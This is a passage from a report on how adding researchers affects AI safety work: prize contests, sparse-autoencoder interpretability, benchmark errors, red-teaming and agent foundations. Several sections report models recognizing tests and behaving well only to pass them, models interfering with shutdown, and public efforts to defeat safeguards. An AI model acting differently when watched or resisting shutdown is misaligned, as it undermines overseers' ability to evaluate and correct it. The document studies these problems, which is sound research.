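The contest's design probably made this worse, because entrants started from the same report and mostly worked without seeing each other's proposals. Sharing ideas helped when it happened. One participant, who had won an earlier prize for an ELK idea, estimated that he would have been half as likely to think of it without a public comment by another participant, Scott Viteri, and suggested giving Viteri a quarter of the money. Publishing proposals as they arrived might have led to more exchanges like this and fewer repeats, but entrants would have had to share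 their ideas while competing for money.

Entries to the Inverse Scaling Prize also followed a few patterns. McKenzie and colleagues sort the 11 winning tasks under four probable causes, and they attribute four of the tasks to the model relying on what it learned in training instead of on its instructions. But similar tasks are less wasteful than similar ELK proposals, because a second task that shows the same weakness in a different setting is evidence that the weakness is general.

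Redwood meant to avoid duplication in REMIX by giving people different behaviors to explain under its staff's direction. Some overlap was desirable because Redwood wanted to know whether its findings held in other models. It is unclear how much unwanted overlap there was.

### What it cost to check the work

Reviewing an ELK proposal required someone who knew the problem well enough to invent a counterexample. ARC has not said how long each review took, but at two hours per proposal, 197 proposals would take one person about ten weeks of full-time work away from their own research.

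Even then, some of the judgments were doubtful. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) conceded that it had made many fuzzy decisions and no doubt plenty of mistakes, which it had no time to correct. When it published the results, one entrant objected that its counterexample did not apply to his proposal. ARC replied that it might have misunderstood him, and he had to restate the idea more precisely. ARC could not practically have held nearly two hundred such conversations.

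Much more of the checking in the Inverse Scaling Prize was routine. With help from Anthropic and DeepMind, the organizers ran each task on models that entrants couldn't access, to guard against tasks that only worked because of a quirk in GPT-3. Paid workers answered a sample of at least 50 questions from each winning task and agreed with the entrants' answers at least 98% of the time. Seventeen volunteers also helped review the submissions.

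Flaws still got through. In the winning logic task, the correct answer to every question was "Yes", so a model could get a perfect score without any reasoning. But an outsider could find such a flaw by looking at the data. One reader tried the published Prompt Injection example on a newer OpenAI model and reported that replacing "sentences" with "inputs" in the instruction fixed the error. Neither check required the organizers' help. Red-teaming contests have a similar advantage.

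Judging whether a task mattered was harder to delegate. Running models of different sizes can show whether performance falls as size increases, but not whether the failure is a sign of future danger. The organizers had to judge that themselves, and many tasks missed the higher prizes because they fell short on this criterion.

Redwood hoped causal scrubbing would similarly reduce the work of checking. But the test can only reject explanations, so someone still has to judge the ones that pass and decide whether the behavior was worth explaining. Across the three events, claims that a computer could test took the least effort to check, but they did not directly address the problem the organizers cared about most.

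### What these trials cannot show

None of the events had a control group, so we can't tell whether the added people sped up the research or slowed it down. ARC's researchers spent part of early 2022 reading proposals, and might have found the same new ideas themselves in that time. Redwood could have had its staff work on a few explanations instead of supervising a large group.

The trials also involved little total effort. If every ELK proposal took as long as Karnofsky's work, the 197 proposals would total two or three years of one person's full-time work. Forty people in REMIX for a month would total just over three years. This effort came in stretches of a few days or weeks, while Soares thinks serial work requires years of study. The ELK prize is therefore fair evidence that many brief attempts will repeat each other, but little evidence of what thirty people could do with five years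 each.

Finally, the participants selected themselves. A prize attracts people who already have an idea, or enough spare time to look for one, while a paid month in Berkeley attracts people who can leave their work or studies. ARC counted only people who submitted something, so nobody knows how many others read the report, spent a weekend on it and gave up. Including them would lower the average output per person. But some of the strongest researchers probably ignored the prizes because they already had work they considered more important.

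## Interpretability: open tools, released model internals and sparse autoencoders

The prize contests and REMIX each lasted weeks or months, but mechanistic interpretability has drawn in newcomers for much longer. The podcast host Robert Wiblin says it grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Many of them worked on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a line of research that was easy to divide among them. Several teams later tested whether the method had become useful.

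### How the cost of entry fell

An interpretability researcher needs a model whose weights, the numbers it learns in training, are public. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and record its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Customers of a closed model normally see only the text it produces. OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 in 2019, and newcomers could later also use Pythia from the non-profit EleutherAI, Llama from Meta and Gemma from Google. The smallest of these models run on an ordinary computer.

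Researchers also need code that can record activations and change them while the model runs. Neel Nanda, who now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, created a widely used library for this called TransformerLens, according to the online profile *Neel Nanda*. In December 2022 he also published a list of 200 open problems, graded by difficulty, so newcomers could start without finding their own question.

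Trained SAEs were harder to supply because training them on a large model is expensive. On July 31, 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) released Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. Making it took about 15% of the computing power used to train the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and required storing about 20 pebibytes of activations, roughly as much data as a million copies of English Wikipedia. The release let newcomers freely download SAEs that they could not have paid to train.

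Google DeepMind (2025) followed with Gemma Scope 2 on December 19, 2025, and credited the first release with enabling research on hallucination and on secret information stored in a model. The new collection covers every layer of ten Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, most of the SAEs have about 16,000 or 262,000 features, and the largest have a million. Google's *Gemma Scope 2* shows how to load an SAE in a few lines of code with SAELens, an open library. People who don't want to write code can type a sentence into the website Neuronpedia and see which features become active.

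In 2025 Anthropic also released its circuit-tracing tools, which Arb Research lists among the company's safety outputs. These tools graph how features influenced each other as a model produced its answer. They rely on transcoders, which resemble SAEs but imitate the computation inside a layer. Gemma Scope 2 includes transcoders for every layer, but tracing circuits through its larger models can still require a lot of computing power.

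The most capable models remain closed. OpenAI has trained SAEs on GPT-4 and Anthropic on Claude 3 Sonnet, but outsiders can't repeat this work without the weights. Someone who explains a behavior in the largest Gemma 3 model has to guess whether the explanation also holds in Gemini, Google's closed model family. Open tools have made models in general easier to study, but outsiders still lack access to the internals of the models that raise the most serious safety concerns.

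### One formula with many variants

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, write the basic SAE as follows:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations at one point in the model. The first line, the encoder, turns it into a longer list $h$ with one number for each feature. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so each feature is either off or has a positive strength. The second line, the decoder, gives each feature a direction and adds these directions in proportion to the features' strengths. The result, $\hat{x}$, is the SAE's reconstruction of $x$. The letters $W$ and $b$ stand for numbers that the SAE learns.

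Training minimizes the loss $\mathcal{L}$. Its first term is the reconstruction error, which measures how far $\hat{x}$ is from $x$. The second is the sum of all the feature strengths, multiplied by $\lambda$, which the researcher chooses. This sparsity penalty pushes the SAE to describe each input with few active features.

Suppose that using one more feature at strength 0.5 would lower the reconstruction error by 0.3. If $\lambda$ is 0.4, the feature adds 0.2 to the penalty, so training favors using it. If $\lambda$ is 0.8, it adds 0.4, so training favors leaving it out, which makes the reconstruction less exact.

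The formula doesn't measure whether a person can understand a feature or whether the model uses it. Researchers hope that sparse features will have both properties, but Karvonen and colleagues describe an extreme case in which they would not. An SAE with unlimited features could reconstruct every input perfectly with a single active feature and still give no meaningful insight into the model.

A new variant usually changes one part of this design. TopK keeps the $k$ strongest features and sets the rest to zero, which makes the sparsity penalty unnecessary. JumpReLU gives each feature a learned threshold, below which it stays off. Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct the input several times, first with a small part of the feature list and then with larger parts. This encourages the small part to learn general concepts and the other features to learn details.

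Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, give the publication dates of eight designs:

| Design | Published | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU (original) | October 4, 2023 | The basic formula |
| ReLU (updated) | April 26, 2024 | A revised training method |
| Gated | May 1, 2024 | Decides separately whether a feature is active and how strongly |
| TopK | June 6, 2024 | Keeps a fixed number of features for each input |
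| JumpReLU | July 19, 2024 | Learns a threshold for each feature |
| BatchTopK | July 19, 2024 | Keeps a fixed number of features on average across a batch of inputs |
| p-annealing | July 31, 2024 | Changes the form of the penalty during training |
| Matryoshka | December 19, 2024 | Reconstructs the input with nested parts of the feature list |

Six of the eight appeared within about three months of each other. Such projects need little coordination between teams. A team can take an existing training program, rewrite a few lines and compare its SAE with earlier ones on the same open model, and anyone can check the comparison.

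Most teams compared sparse autoencoder designs by how accurately they reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity. This score was convenient because it needed no human judgment, but it measured how well the autoencoders did what they were trained to do. An improvement helped alignment only if better reconstructions also made models easier to understand or control.

### Better scores and unstable features

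Karvonen and colleagues tested this assumption with SAEBench, a set of eight automated measures that can be run on any SAE in one to two hours. One measure checks whether researchers can change a single fact without disturbing related ones, for example by making a model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer that Parisians speak French. Another measures feature absorption, in which a general feature misses arbitrary cases because more specific features respond to them instead. For example, a feature for words that start with "S" might respond to 95% of such words but miss the rest.

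The team trained more than 200 SAEs in seven designs. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations slightly worse than TopK and BatchTopK, but at the usual levels of sparsity they did best on five of the eight measures. Most other designs got worse at separating concepts as their number of features grew. Researchers who relied only on the usual reconstruction score might have rejected the most promising design. Matryoshka SAEs reduced known faults, but simpler methods without SAEs still did better on several of the benchmark's tasks.

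Another test examined whether the features SAEs find belong to the model or are partly products of SAE training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. They paired each feature in one SAE with its closest available counterpart in another, and counted it as shared if the two were similar enough. Two SAEs with about 32,000 features, trained on the small model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of them. Two with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

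Training more SAEs did not quickly solve the problem, since with nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in one still had no counterpart in any of the others. Many of these unshared features were easy to interpret, so interpretability doesn't prove that a feature is a basic unit of the model. TopK SAEs were also less consistent than the older ReLU design, even at the same sparsity. Improving reconstruction had apparently made the features somewhat less reproducible, which the usual score didn't measure.

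Later work makes this instability look less damaging. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a feature had on average about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. That is much higher than the earlier figures, but GPT-2 is a small model and these SAEs had only about 16,000 features. Paulo and Belrose had already found more overlap between smaller SAEs.

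The unstable features also had less effect on the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features are active less often, but removing the unstable ones still did much less damage. Together, the unstable features covered roughly the same region of the activations in each run, but the SAEs seemed to divide that region differently each time. This helps people who want a useful description of a model, but it gives little support to the hope of a complete list of its true features.

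### Tests on practical tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAEs offer a practical advantage in probing. Probes, which are also used in work on latent knowledge, are small classifiers that predict something from a model's activations, such as whether a prompt is about politics. If SAE features correspond to meaningful concepts, a probe that reads only a few of them should be less likely to learn misleading patterns, especially when training data is poor.

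The team collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a newspaper headline had appeared on the front page or whether one statement followed logically from another. For each task, they picked whichever of five ordinary probing methods did best on one set of examples, then measured its accuracy on another set. They then repeated this with SAE probes among the options, so SAEs would get credit only if a researcher could tell in advance when to use them.

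Under normal conditions the procedure chose an SAE probe in 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The team then tried four harder conditions, with very few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, or test data that differed from the training data. SAEs gave no consistent advantage in any of them. (For wrong labels and changed data, the team compared an SAE probe directly with an ordinary one, because the usual way of choosing a method would have been unreliable.)

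An SAE feature can detect less than its label suggests. One feature labeled "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, but it did much worse when the text was translated into French because it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

The study also shows why earlier results had looked better. In October 2024 Anthropic researchers had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset. Their probes used information from every word in a prompt, whereas those of Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last word. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried a similar approach, SAE probes won on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. That share fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes also had a good way to use every word. The team also compared the eight SAE designs and found no statistically significant improvement in the newer ones.

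In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels write that promising results for SAEs repeatedly misled them until they built stronger comparisons. They had hoped SAEs would outperform the alternatives, so they are unlikely to have chosen tasks to make SAEs look bad. Their experience also suggests that other teams with similar hopes may have accepted promising results without building stronger comparisons.

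In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published negative results on a task closer to safety, detecting when a user wants help with something harmful. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts, some of which used known tricks to get around a model's safeguards. They tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with tricks that were not in the training data. Some test prompts were harmless requests that contained harmful text, such as a request to repeat the text in capital letters.

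Ordinary linear probes, which calculate a weighted sum of the activations, were nearly perfect even on the new prompts. A probe that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A probe that used about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than a linear probe on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse when they were given the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, so the SAE had probably discarded some of the relevant information.

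Smith and colleagues did not think this result alone was enough to change direction, but other groups had found similar problems with probing, removing knowledge from models, and steering (changing a model's behavior by altering its activations). The DeepMind team therefore made basic SAE research a lower priority. It speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested" in SAEs, but did not think everyone should stop working on them.

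### The uses that held up

SAEs have been more useful when researchers do not yet know what they are looking for. The DeepMind team used them to find accidental formatting differences between its harmful and harmless prompts, which a probe could have learned instead of harmful intent. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE feature to discover that AI-written texts in one dataset tended to end in a period, while human ones tended to end in a space. They later found the same flaw with an ordinary probe, but existing SAE tools made it considerably easier to notice.

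Researchers have also used SAEs to extract a hidden goal that others had trained into a model, and to discover that a model represents whether it can recall facts about a person or thing. An ordinary probe is less helpful in these cases because researchers must first choose what it should detect.

In the discussion of the probing study, one defender of SAEs argued that even a perfect SAE might have lost to an ordinary probe. The model may not represent a concept directly at the layer studied, or the concept may consist of many small features when a probe on SAE features can use only a few. An ordinary probe could still combine hundreds of weak signals. Another participant accepted that the results mattered little to anyone who wanted SAEs only for discovery, but added that SAEs are less useful in practice if they capture the model's own concepts and not the ones people care about.

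Given this reply, the probing results are strong evidence against using current SAEs to detect a concept for which researchers already have examples, but weak evidence about using them to discover new concepts. Defenders of SAEs have also disputed the steering results. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, cited in *CE-Bench* (2025), argue that SAEs steer models well if researchers select the right features.

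DeepMind's later actions fit this narrower reading. It released Gemma Scope 2 nine months after making SAE research a lower priority. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gemma Scope 2* that they were responding to a "surge" of work that used SAEs to study how models produce complex behavior. An agenda may therefore need few additional people to improve a tool, even if many others can still make good use of it.

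### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025 the Google DeepMind team applied these lessons to its whole research program. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's shift from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to working on specific safety problems. Researchers begin with a goal for future AI systems, such as preventing them from behaving differently during tests. They then choose a proxy task, a measurable problem in current models where success would be evidence of progress toward that goal. They try simple methods first and develop complicated ones only if the simple ones fail.

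The team's main example comes from Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model's rate of misaligned behavior in Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Researchers found a direction in its activations that corresponded to recognizing tests. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the direction with a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better despite years of research on them.

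Pragmatic projects are also easy to divide, because each team can choose its own proxy task and test whether its method beats a simple one. DeepMind thinks an additional interpretability researcher is now more likely to make a difference on these projects than on ambitious reverse-engineering. Outsiders could not have done the Sonnet experiment, which required access to the model's internals, but they can train an open model to have a hidden goal and challenge another team to discover it. It is uncertain how well success in this exercise carries over to goals that arise by accident.

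Proxy tasks can also mislead. DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that recognizes only explicit statements such as "I should lie now". It would score very well on a benchmark full of such statements but miss a model that deceives people strategically. If many teams compete on one proxy task, they could repeat the mistake that SAE researchers made with reconstruction scores. DeepMind therefore advises researchers to keep looking for ways success on the proxy task could differ from success on the real goal.

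Some critics think the change goes too far. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that people can rarely predict the uses of the most important scientific breakthroughs. Newton, for example, could not have justified his work on mechanics by its later applications. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) argues that comparing interpretability with simpler methods on practical tasks selects for work that wins the comparison, whether or not it improves understanding. It also criticizes newer methods that put a model's activations into words, because the descriptions may be invented and researchers can't trace them to particular activations.

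The objection is strongest for discoveries that would take many years to become useful. But researchers who accept it still need another way to notice when a line of work is failing, and SAE research had none for over a year. DeepMind suggests exploring freely for about two weeks before looking for a task that could confirm an insight, and it still considers ambitious reverse-engineering one of several reasonable bets.

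Both kinds of work continue in 2026. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimated that pragmatic work had 30 to 60 full-time equivalents. Research on SAEs has moved partly toward explaining their faults, as in the study by Gerasimov and colleagues, but people also keep applying SAEs to new kinds of systems. In *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness*, DuPlessie (2026) tried them on a network that had learned a simple task by trial and error, and found many interpretable features but also many that never became active. One person can complete a project like this, but its result provides little evidence about whether SAEs can make advanced AI safer.

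### Whether parallel work delayed the important test

The original SAE design dates from October 2023, and the two large tests on probing appeared 16 and 17 months later. Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two earlier negative results on practical tasks, from September and October 2024. Seven of the eight designs were public by then. Researchers had been using probes since at least 2016, so someone could probably have run a smaller comparison by early 2024.

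DeepMind's account supports the view that the test came late. Its team's two main goals had been to scale SAEs to larger models and to study their basic science. The team says it learned little in the first six months about whether SAEs could describe any activation in an interpretable way. It thinks it would have progressed much faster if it had measured success on proxy tasks instead of reconstruction scores.

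On the other hand, the parallel projects supplied much of what the later tests needed. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs from Gemma Scope, and their comparison of designs used SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues had trained. A small comparison in early 2024 would have used weaker SAEs, and defenders could reasonably have said that better ones would soon do well. The later result was more convincing because the improved designs failed too, and because several groups had reached similar conclusions on different tasks.

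Newcomers also contributed to the tests. SAEBench and the probing study both came out of the MATS fellowship program, under experienced mentors. Junior researchers can therefore help build good comparisons, although a senior researcher, Nanda, suggested one of the checks that overturned an early result favoring SAEs.

The parallel work probably delayed a useful test by six months to a year, mainly because the teams shared a score, and then made the answer more reliable. Ten more teams working on reconstruction would not have revealed the problem, but one team with a practical task and strong comparisons might have. Redwood's researchers, in a much smaller interpretability effort, also began to doubt their explanations only after building a way to test them.

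This estimate depends on a guess about what researchers would otherwise have done. With fewer people, the field might have tested SAEs earlier because it had fewer variants to pursue, or later because nobody had released the necessary tools. The SAE case shows that an agenda can absorb many researchers, steadily improve on its main score and still make little progress on the uses that justified it. We can't infer from it how often this happens, since researchers examined SAEs closely partly because they had become so popular.

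An agenda that is about to grow can benefit from assigning a few newcomers to test its methods against simpler ones. If twenty people had joined SAE research in early 2024, a fair comparison with simple probes by two of them could have given the other eighteen a better reason to continue or stop.

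## Evaluations and red-teaming: many contributors and the cost of checking their work

SAE researchers worked for more than a year without a good test of whether their method was useful. Evaluation researchers produce tests, and nearly a thousand people have written questions for a single one. A group that large can contribute a lot, but finding the mistakes in its work takes considerable effort.

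### How an evaluation is built

Suppose a government institute worries that AI systems could speed up AI research before anyone has adequate safeguards. Someone must first turn this worry into a threat specific enough to test, such as a model that can do a full day of machine learning engineering without help. A few people who know how regulators and developers will use the result can do this, and adding more helps little. A mistake at this stage makes all the later work less useful.

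Task writers then create problems that stand in for the threat, such as a slow training program the model must speed up. Many people can share this step. The open library Inspect Evals includes a set of 100 programming tasks that took 500 person-hours to write, an average of five hours each.

The writers also need a scoring rule. Measuring whether a model's answer was manipulative is harder than timing a program. For questions like this, evaluators often write a rubric, which takes expertise to do well, and have another model apply it, which takes mostly computing power.

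A human baseline measures how well skilled people do on the same tasks as the model. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, experts with doctorates in the relevant field get 65% right, which makes a model's score much easier to interpret. Many people can share the work of producing a baseline because each person works alone.

During validation, reviewers look for tasks that nobody can solve, that models can solve with a trick, or that the scoring rule grades wrongly. Afterwards, somebody has to maintain the evaluation, because the software it relies on changes and models may learn published answers in training.

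Applicants to the UK AI Security Institute's *Evals bounty* submitted a design by the end of November 2024, and those who passed this stage had until March 2025 to build it. Reviewers could therefore reject a weak idea before anyone spent months on it.

### What happened to a shared library

Inspect Evals began in May 2024 as a set of examples for Inspect, the institute's software for running evaluations. Volunteers mostly rewrote evaluations that other researchers had published, so that anyone could run them in the same way. In *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) describe how they organized this work once the library had more than 70 evaluations.

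Volunteers joined for five weeks, with one project manager for every five to ten engineers. Each engineer wrote a plan, which the manager and another volunteer reviewed before any coding began. Engineers then worked in pairs and tested each other's evaluations on part of the data.

Results had to be within 5% of the originals. Larger differences were fairly common, often because the original researchers had not published their exact settings, and someone had to investigate each one. Reviewers also read logs by hand to check that broken tools weren't causing failures, and repeated the manual tests whenever an evaluation changed. To save money, contributors often tested only a random sample, costing at most $100 or covering 10–20% of the data, so they could miss rare faults.

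Abbas and colleagues concluded that these groups increased contributions while maintaining quality. But on May 8, 2026, with more than 120 evaluations in the library, the maintainers stopped accepting code for new ones, partly because evaluations in one package can need conflicting versions of other software. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* also explains that thoroughly checking every submission created too much friction and did not scale.

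Contributors now keep an evaluation in their own repository and submit a short file that points to it. An AI agent checks that the evaluation runs and matches its description, but failing most of the quality tests no longer blocks a submission. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), the maintainers also accept code changes only from people they have already approved. The list of evaluations can keep growing under these rules, but users have to judge more of the quality themselves.

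The volunteers also had little part in choosing what to test. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* says the library generally doesn't accept an individual's own design unless others have published or adopted it. One version of the library's list has 21 evaluations under "Knowledge" and six under "Scheming", the category for models secretly working against human oversight. Making existing tests easier to run is useful, but it doesn't fill gaps in the research they came from.

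### Writing questions faster than experts can check them

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI asked people to write new questions instead. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) reports nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions. The organizers offered $500,000 in prizes, and co-authorship to anyone with an accepted question.

Contributors first tried their questions on several leading models, and could submit a question only if the models failed. They made over 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 went to human review, and the final public set has 2,500 questions. Reviewers with graduate degrees helped improve promising questions, but they didn't have to fully verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes.

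The test for difficulty probably made errors more common. A question with a wrong official answer looks difficult because a model that solves it correctly is marked wrong. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong answers, nearly all of those 3,500 questions would pass the test, and they would make up over a quarter of the 13,000 sent to reviewers.

After two audit rounds of 200 questions each, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public set. In a sample from biology, chemistry and health, the figure was about 18%, or 25% counting every question that any reviewer objected to. In several cases, only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed the answer. One expert is therefore often not enough to check a question.

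*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Alibaba, later reviewed all 2,500 questions. It accepted 668 without changes, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. For each revised question, two independent groups of experts proposed corrections and a third group decided between them. Models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the new version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose original wording or answer had been wrong.

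The team accepted questions conservatively and often could not settle a case because it lacked the right specialist, so these figures don't mean that three-quarters of the questions had wrong answers. The audit still took much more expert work per question than the original review, and over a quarter of the questions remained unresolved.

### Errors in benchmarks written by experts or built by program

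The problem remains even when the writers are carefully selected. Expert mathematicians write and vet the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark run by Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, an update on June 12, 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The corrected set has 338 problems, so solving each one once would take nearly 1,700 hours at five hours per problem. Few mathematicians could check problems outside their own specialty.

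SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, has similar faults, although its creators used a program to extract tasks from the history of code repositories instead of having a crowd write them. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended it in place of an older benchmark. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation that July after auditing the 731 public tasks.

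OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five experienced engineers also reviewed each flagged task, about 1,430 reviews in all, and found 249 broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI therefore estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

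Some tests reject correct solutions because they require details missing from the instructions, and others accept incomplete solutions. The best models already passed 80.3% of the tasks, which would be impossible if 30% were unsolvable. Some models must have passed broken tasks because the tests were weak, or because they guessed or remembered the hidden requirements.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the whole benchmark by one person, who judged 15–24% of the cases unsolvable. The auditor reported this to the maintainers and received no reply. A capable outsider can evidently find many of the faults, but someone with authority over the benchmark still has to correct them.

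### Alignment evaluations have no answer key

Humanity's Last Exam, FrontierMath and SWE-bench Pro measure capability, so their error rates may not apply to tests of whether a model deceives people or resists control. Nobody appears to have published an item-by-item audit of an alignment evaluation on a similar scale, perhaps because such tests rarely have a correct answer to check against.

The closest equivalents examine one test at a time. In a study that Arb Research lists among Google DeepMind's 2025 work, Rajamanoharan and Nanda examined whether models that had interfered with attempts to shut them down were trying to preserve themselves or had received ambiguous instructions. When they told the models clearly that shutdown took priority over finishing the task, the models stopped resisting.

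This fault resembles the incomplete instructions in SWE-bench Pro, but it is harder to notice. An engineer can find a missing requirement by comparing a test with its instructions, whereas finding out why a model disobeyed requires thinking of another explanation and designing an experiment to test it. Adding a hundred scenarios with the same ambiguity would have made the original conclusion look stronger without making it more accurate.

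Models that recognize tests cause a similar problem. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so Abbas and colleagues calculate how many times, $K$, to repeat each question:

$$\frac{E[\sigma_i^2]}{K} \ll \mathrm{Var}(\bar{x})$$

Further repetitions of each question add little once the average variation between repeated answers to the same question, divided by the number of repetitions, is much smaller than the variation between questions. Adding questions can then reduce the remaining random error, but neither more repetitions nor more questions will help if the model behaves differently because it knows it is being tested.

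If a model never misbehaves in 100 test conversations, evaluators can be fairly confident that it misbehaves in fewer than 3% of such conversations. If it never misbehaves in 10,000, they could lower that limit to 0.03%. But if the model behaves well because it recognizes the test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes did, the larger test gives a more precise estimate that is still wrong about how the model behaves outside tests.

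### The shortage of long tasks

METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete on their own, has too few long tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks would take a skilled person 16 hours or longer, so one extra success changes an AI system's score on them by 20 percentage points. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

More people would help here. METR would need about 100 such tasks to reduce the typical random error to about five percentage points for a model that succeeds half the time. Baseline attempts by three people on each task would take at least 4,800 hours in total, or about two and a half years of full-time work for one person, not counting the time to write the tasks. The attempts are independent, so a large team could do them at once. The main obstacles are probably the cost and the supply of skilled people.

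The team would also have to finish before the tasks became too easy for new models. On SWE-bench Pro, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An evaluation that takes a year to write and check may therefore not be hard enough by the time it is ready.

### Public red-teaming

Red-teaming can involve even larger groups, because participants need little preparation and their findings are easy to confirm. About 2,200 people took part in a public exercise at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023. Such totals don't show how many different weaknesses people found. If one participant in five notices a particular weakness, a hundred participants will report it about 20 times, and most of those reports will be duplicates.

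A better reason to invite many people is that some findings are rare. Anthropic first tested a set of safeguards with 183 participants, who spent an estimated 3,000 hours over two months without fully defeating them. In February 2025 it opened a revised version to the public as a challenge with several levels. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours in total, and four of them completed every level.

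A random group of 50 of those participants would have had slightly less than a 50% chance of including any of the four. The larger group was therefore valuable, even though most of its members did not complete the challenge. But the two exercises don't show that the extra people caused the difference, because Anthropic had also changed the safeguards to refuse fewer harmless requests.

A large group also can't decide which findings matter most. The Inverse Scaling Prize had this problem with flaws that were easy to demonstrate but hard to connect to real harm. Developers then have to fix a weakness without making the model refuse ordinary requests, and outsiders usually can't do that for a closed model.

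### Using contributors as checkers

Reviewers are scarce partly because of how organizers divide the work. Having two people independently work out a full solution to each of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam would have required 5,000 checks, or about five per contributor. Matching people to questions across more than a hundred subjects would have been difficult, but many contributors could probably have checked a few questions close to their own field.

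*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a mathematics workshop that used its contributors in this way. Everyone had to write a full solution, even though the evaluation used only the final answer, and several people found their own mistakes in the process. Contributors could then see each other's questions and solutions, and their discussions led to further corrections, some major. After an AI review, the original authors rechecked every question that no model had solved.

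Evaluations and red-teaming can make good use of many more people if a good share of them check tasks, run human baselines and maintain existing tests. Capability evaluations have the most room for them, because a competent outsider can often tell whether an answer is right. Alignment evaluations depend more on the few researchers who can think of an innocent explanation for bad behavior, or a worrying one for good behavior, and design an experiment to test which explanation is right.

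## Agent foundations: small numbers and long study

Agent foundations depends even more than alignment evaluations on a few people's judgment, because its researchers often have to work out what to prove. John Wentworth and David Lorell's work on natural latents is an example. Shallow Review's *Theory* lists it under a neighboring agenda, natural abstractions, but people who train in agent foundations study the same problem.

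### From a question about concepts to a theorem

Informally, the question is whether two minds that learn about the same world will have concepts that translate into each other. This matters for alignment because people need to refer to things in an AI system's model of the world. ARC considered this the core difficulty of ELK. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine pointed out that two models can make exactly the same predictions with completely different internal concepts. Yet people do understand each other, and neural networks seem to contain many human concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) looked for conditions that guarantee a translation.

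They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Suppose these are the detailed states of two distant parts of a container of gas. Each agent explains how the parts are related by means of a latent variable $\Lambda$, a quantity that the agent infers but doesn't observe. Alice uses the temperature. Bob may use anything that meets a condition called mediation:

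$$P[X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda] = P[X_1 \mid \Lambda]\,P[X_2 \mid \Lambda]$$

In words, once you know $\Lambda$, looking at one part of the gas tells you nothing more about the other. Temperature meets this condition. It also meets a second one, redundancy, because you can work out the temperature from either part alone:

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) \le \epsilon, \qquad H(\Lambda \mid X_2) \le \epsilon$$

Here $H$ is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about $\Lambda$ after seeing one part. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. In the exact case, $\epsilon$ is zero. A natural latent is a variable that meets both conditions.

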